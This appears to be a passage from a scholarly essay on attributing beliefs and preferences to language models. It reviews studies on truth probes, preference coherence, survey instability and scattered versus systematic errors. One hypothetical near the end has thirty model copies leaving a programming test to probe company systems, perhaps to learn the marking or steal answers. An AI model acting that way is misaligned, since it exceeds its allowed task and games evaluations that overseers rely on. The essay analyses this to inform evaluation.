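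Herrmann and Levinstein connect their first two requirements, accuracy and coherence, with Davidson's principle of charity. They see little point in crediting a model with beliefs if its success doesn't depend on representing things correctly. But they don't require accuracy about everything, and they give "Most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins" as an example of a claim too unsettled to use in the test. Coherence is easier to check, because we don't need to know whether multivitamins work to see that a model shouldn't mark both that claim and its negation as true.

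The tests fail when researchers apply them one at a time. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on simple statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. An interpreter who trusted the probe might have concluded that the model had contradictory beliefs, when the probe had probably picked up something other than truth. Coherence alone is no better, because a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe can be as consistent as one that tracks truth.

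There is also weak evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the internal difference between true and false sentences wasn't quite the same for positive sentences about cities as for negative ones.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered testing whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence, instead of whether they are true, and they admit that this may be more appealing philosophically. Developers choose what a model reads, so they could feed it falsehoods, as Descartes's demon would, and a model that drew sensible conclusions from them would fail a test of accuracy. They chose accuracy anyway because it is easier to test and does more to explain why models succeed. These are good practical reasons to treat accuracy as a sign of belief in models trained on ordinary text, but they don't show that a believer must be mostly right.

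### The case for full attribution, and a sceptic's reply

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much bolder view, that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They argue from what the model visibly does and from connections between mental capacities. For example, someone who grants that it answers questions will find it hard to deny that it knows some of the answers, and therefore believes them. They reject arguments that start from low-level details, such as the claim that the model is just a next-word predictor.

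Cappelen and Dever aren't much troubled by a model's inconsistent answers. They argue that false statements and failures of reasoning don't show that a model isn't an agent, since people make similar mistakes. The students who got the Linda problem wrong had beliefs too, but we could make sense of those students in many other ways. The comparison helps Cappelen and Dever only if we can make similar sense of the model's other answers, which we have to check.

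In 2022, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system does with how it does it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans came to keep track of the truth in the process. Similarly, a model might need to represent what is true to predict text well. This answers Shanahan's argument, but whether models do represent the truth is still an open question.

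A sceptic can also challenge the observations that Cappelen and Dever start from. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with earlier critics that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphizing assumptions. If so, someone who reports that "the model answered my question" is claiming more than they observed. The two yeses support this objection, because the second makes us doubt that the first was an answer. The objection is much weaker on subjects where the model gives the same response however we phrase the question.

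### Do large models have coherent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' preferences were circular, like those of the man who wanted to rent a house. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and required 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering A or B. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

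In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a circle. Choosing at random within each pair would have made a quarter of them circular, since two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are circular.

Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², and predicted the choices with the formula

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*)/√(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)),

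where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If *x* has an average value of 1, *y* has 0 and both variances are 0.25, the model should choose *x* about 92 per cent of the time. These values predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest value more than 60 per cent of the time.

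Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

The method is charitable in one respect. If a model always picks option A, combining its answers from the two orders makes it look indifferent between the outcomes, even though it may not have compared them at all.

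Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability. They gave five leading models, including GPT-4o, an opinion survey and changed only its format. Some versions reversed the order of the answers, and others asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries when people took the survey. The researchers had set the randomness in the models' replies to zero, so chance could not explain the shifts.

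Khan and colleagues also retested GPT-4o's preferences between lives in 11 countries. When it had to favour one country, it ranked lives in some countries above lives in others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When it could choose "No preference", it did so for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers result largely from how researchers ask the question.

That is a good reason not to say that GPT-4o simply values some lives more than others. But if the model were indifferent, its forced choices should be more or less random, and they would not produce a consistent ranking. Something in the model favoured some countries, even if the tendency disappeared when a neutral answer was available. We could test how much this tendency matters by giving the model a task, such as dividing aid between countries, that doesn't ask it to compare lives. If the ranking predicts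 how the model divides the money, the neutral answers are misleading; otherwise, there is little reason to call the ranking a value.

### Scattered errors and systematic ones

An engineer who finds a model making mistakes needs to know whether it makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

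error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers define the model's error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. They usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question.

Suppose the correct answer to some question is yes, which we score as 1, and no counts as 0.

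| How often the model says yes | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90 per cent of the time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The last model is the most accurate and has the highest error-incoherence, though its answers vary less than the second model's. So error-incoherence measures how much of a model's remaining error is scattered, not how inconsistent the model is in general or whether it has beliefs.

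Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more scattered their errors became, even when comparing attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made less scattered errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were just as scattered or more so, though the trend on those questions was noisy.

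The researchers expect that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited because they could measure bias only on tasks with a known target, which excludes most of the open-ended situations in which a hidden goal would matter. They also studied models from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. They accept that if developers train a system towards the wrong objective, systematic error could come to dominate as the system improves.

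### One belief behind sixteen answers

The newest evidence is more favourable to attributing beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. The three tasks were deciding whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each task had 500 cases, and they asked the model 16 questions about each case.

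Smolin and Wilder asked language models how likely a patient was to have a disease, and also whether to order a test or accept a bet at given odds. They estimated each model's degree of belief from its answers to one group of questions and used the estimate to predict its answers to the other. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate when the task or the presentation of the decision changed, and representing the degree of belief with two numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

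Smolin and Wilder point out that a single number could encode any behaviour if the rules connecting it to answers were flexible enough, which recalls Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They therefore used only simple rules, such as requiring the model to become either steadily more likely or steadily less likely to order the test as its degree of belief rises. They also took the probabilities the model stated as a rough guide to what it believed.

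These assumptions are a modest form of charity, and the experiment could have shown that they were wrong. They worked poorly for weaker models, which was evidence against treating those models as believers. On the methodological reading, charity should work this way. Attributing beliefs to a model required its answers to change together in a sensible way, but not to be perfectly consistent. A model might say that an event is 60 per cent likely and still turn down a bet that it should accept at that probability. Smolin and Wilder found such mismatches much less often in the most capable models. In weaker models, they could sometimes still find one belief behind answers that didn't quite fit together.

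Their results also give some support to the idea that belief depends on context. They let a model begin reasoning about a case, continued from that point several times, and found that its beliefs could change meaningfully as it reasoned. So it may be better to attribute a belief to the model in one conversation than to the model as a whole.

None of this settles what the model thinks about multivitamins, because in all three tasks it had detailed evidence about a definite yes-or-no fact. Khan and colleagues asked older models about opinions and values, where there may be no fact to track and the further training may reward agreeable replies. A model could have fairly stable beliefs about patients and no stable opinion on many survey topics.

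### What each mistake costs

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook, warns against attributing either too much or too little to these systems. It also calls a model's reports about itself weak evidence, so an engineer can't avoid the problem by asking the model what it wants.

Suppose a programming model deletes a file it should have kept in three of thirty attempts. An engineer who is too quick to see a purpose may decide that the model wants to sabotage the project. She will then waste time looking for a goal that isn't there, when a backup and a second attempt would have solved most of the problem. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, so trying again won't help if the model deletes the file in all thirty attempts.

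Charity can also hide a systematic fault. Suppose a model regularly advises against testing women for kidney disease when it would recommend the test for similar men. A charitable evaluator may assume that the model was responding to something relevant in the women's records. That might be right in one case, but an evaluator who assumes this every time, without checking what the model was responding to, will never discover that it treats women differently.

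The opposite mistake is to dismiss a goal that would have helped predict what a system does next. Suppose thirty copies of a model are taking a programming test on a company's computers, and most of them leave the task and start examining other systems there. An evaluator reads their written reasoning and concludes that they were probably trying to find out how the test was marked, not to steal the answers.

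The two motives lead to different predictions. If the copies wanted the answers, protecting the answers better might stop them next time. If they wanted to understand the marking, they might examine any system they could learn about it from. Someone who refused to attribute any goal to a computer program would have no reason to make either prediction.

The evaluator should treat this motive as a hypothesis, since a model's written reasoning can misrepresent what produced its actions. A random failure is unlikely if most of the copies did the same thing. But if the copies could exchange messages, their actions are not independent evidence for the same goal. The interpretation would be better supported if the motive also predicted what the model did in a test with a different marking system.

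Attributing beliefs also matters for judging honesty because, as Smolin and Wilder note, whether a system is deceiving someone depends on what it believes. If the model tells a customer that multivitamins will help her, it is lying only if it believes they won't. Evaluators can't identify lies without attributing beliefs, but if they attribute them too freely, they will treat mistakes as lies.

### Imagining oneself in the model's place

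Under the principle of humanity, the woman with the multivitamins should ask what she would believe in the model's place. It is hard to say what that place is, because the model has read far more than any person could, may never have seen or tasted anything, and may remember nothing of her previous conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that it doesn't share our evolutionary or cultural history, so we can't assume the common ground we rely on with other people.

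Her imagination may still suggest what to look for, because the model learned from what people wrote. Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later. It discounted the future along a curve shaped much like people's, which makes someone prefer a smaller reward when it is close. A person who had read many articles recommending multivitamins might well believe the pills work, and so might the model.

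She will go wrong where the model's errors have no human counterpart. A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would probably mention it when asked to name a tower there, but the edited model didn't. A person with no preference among eleven countries would be unlikely to rank them consistently just because a form had no box for "No preference". Stich's account, which judges believers by their similarity to us, has the same weakness. And if Cappelen and Dever are right to speculate that models may have thoughts that no human concept can express, neither approach would reveal them.

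Lewis's version of charity may be more useful, because it takes into account the errors we would have made with the subject's evidence and training. With a language model, researchers can test the effect of training instead of imagining it. They can train one copy on articles that praise multivitamins and another on articles that dismiss them, then compare their answers across many wordings. They can also compare the model with others like it. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences, so experience with one such model may be a better guide to the next than the woman's own reactions.
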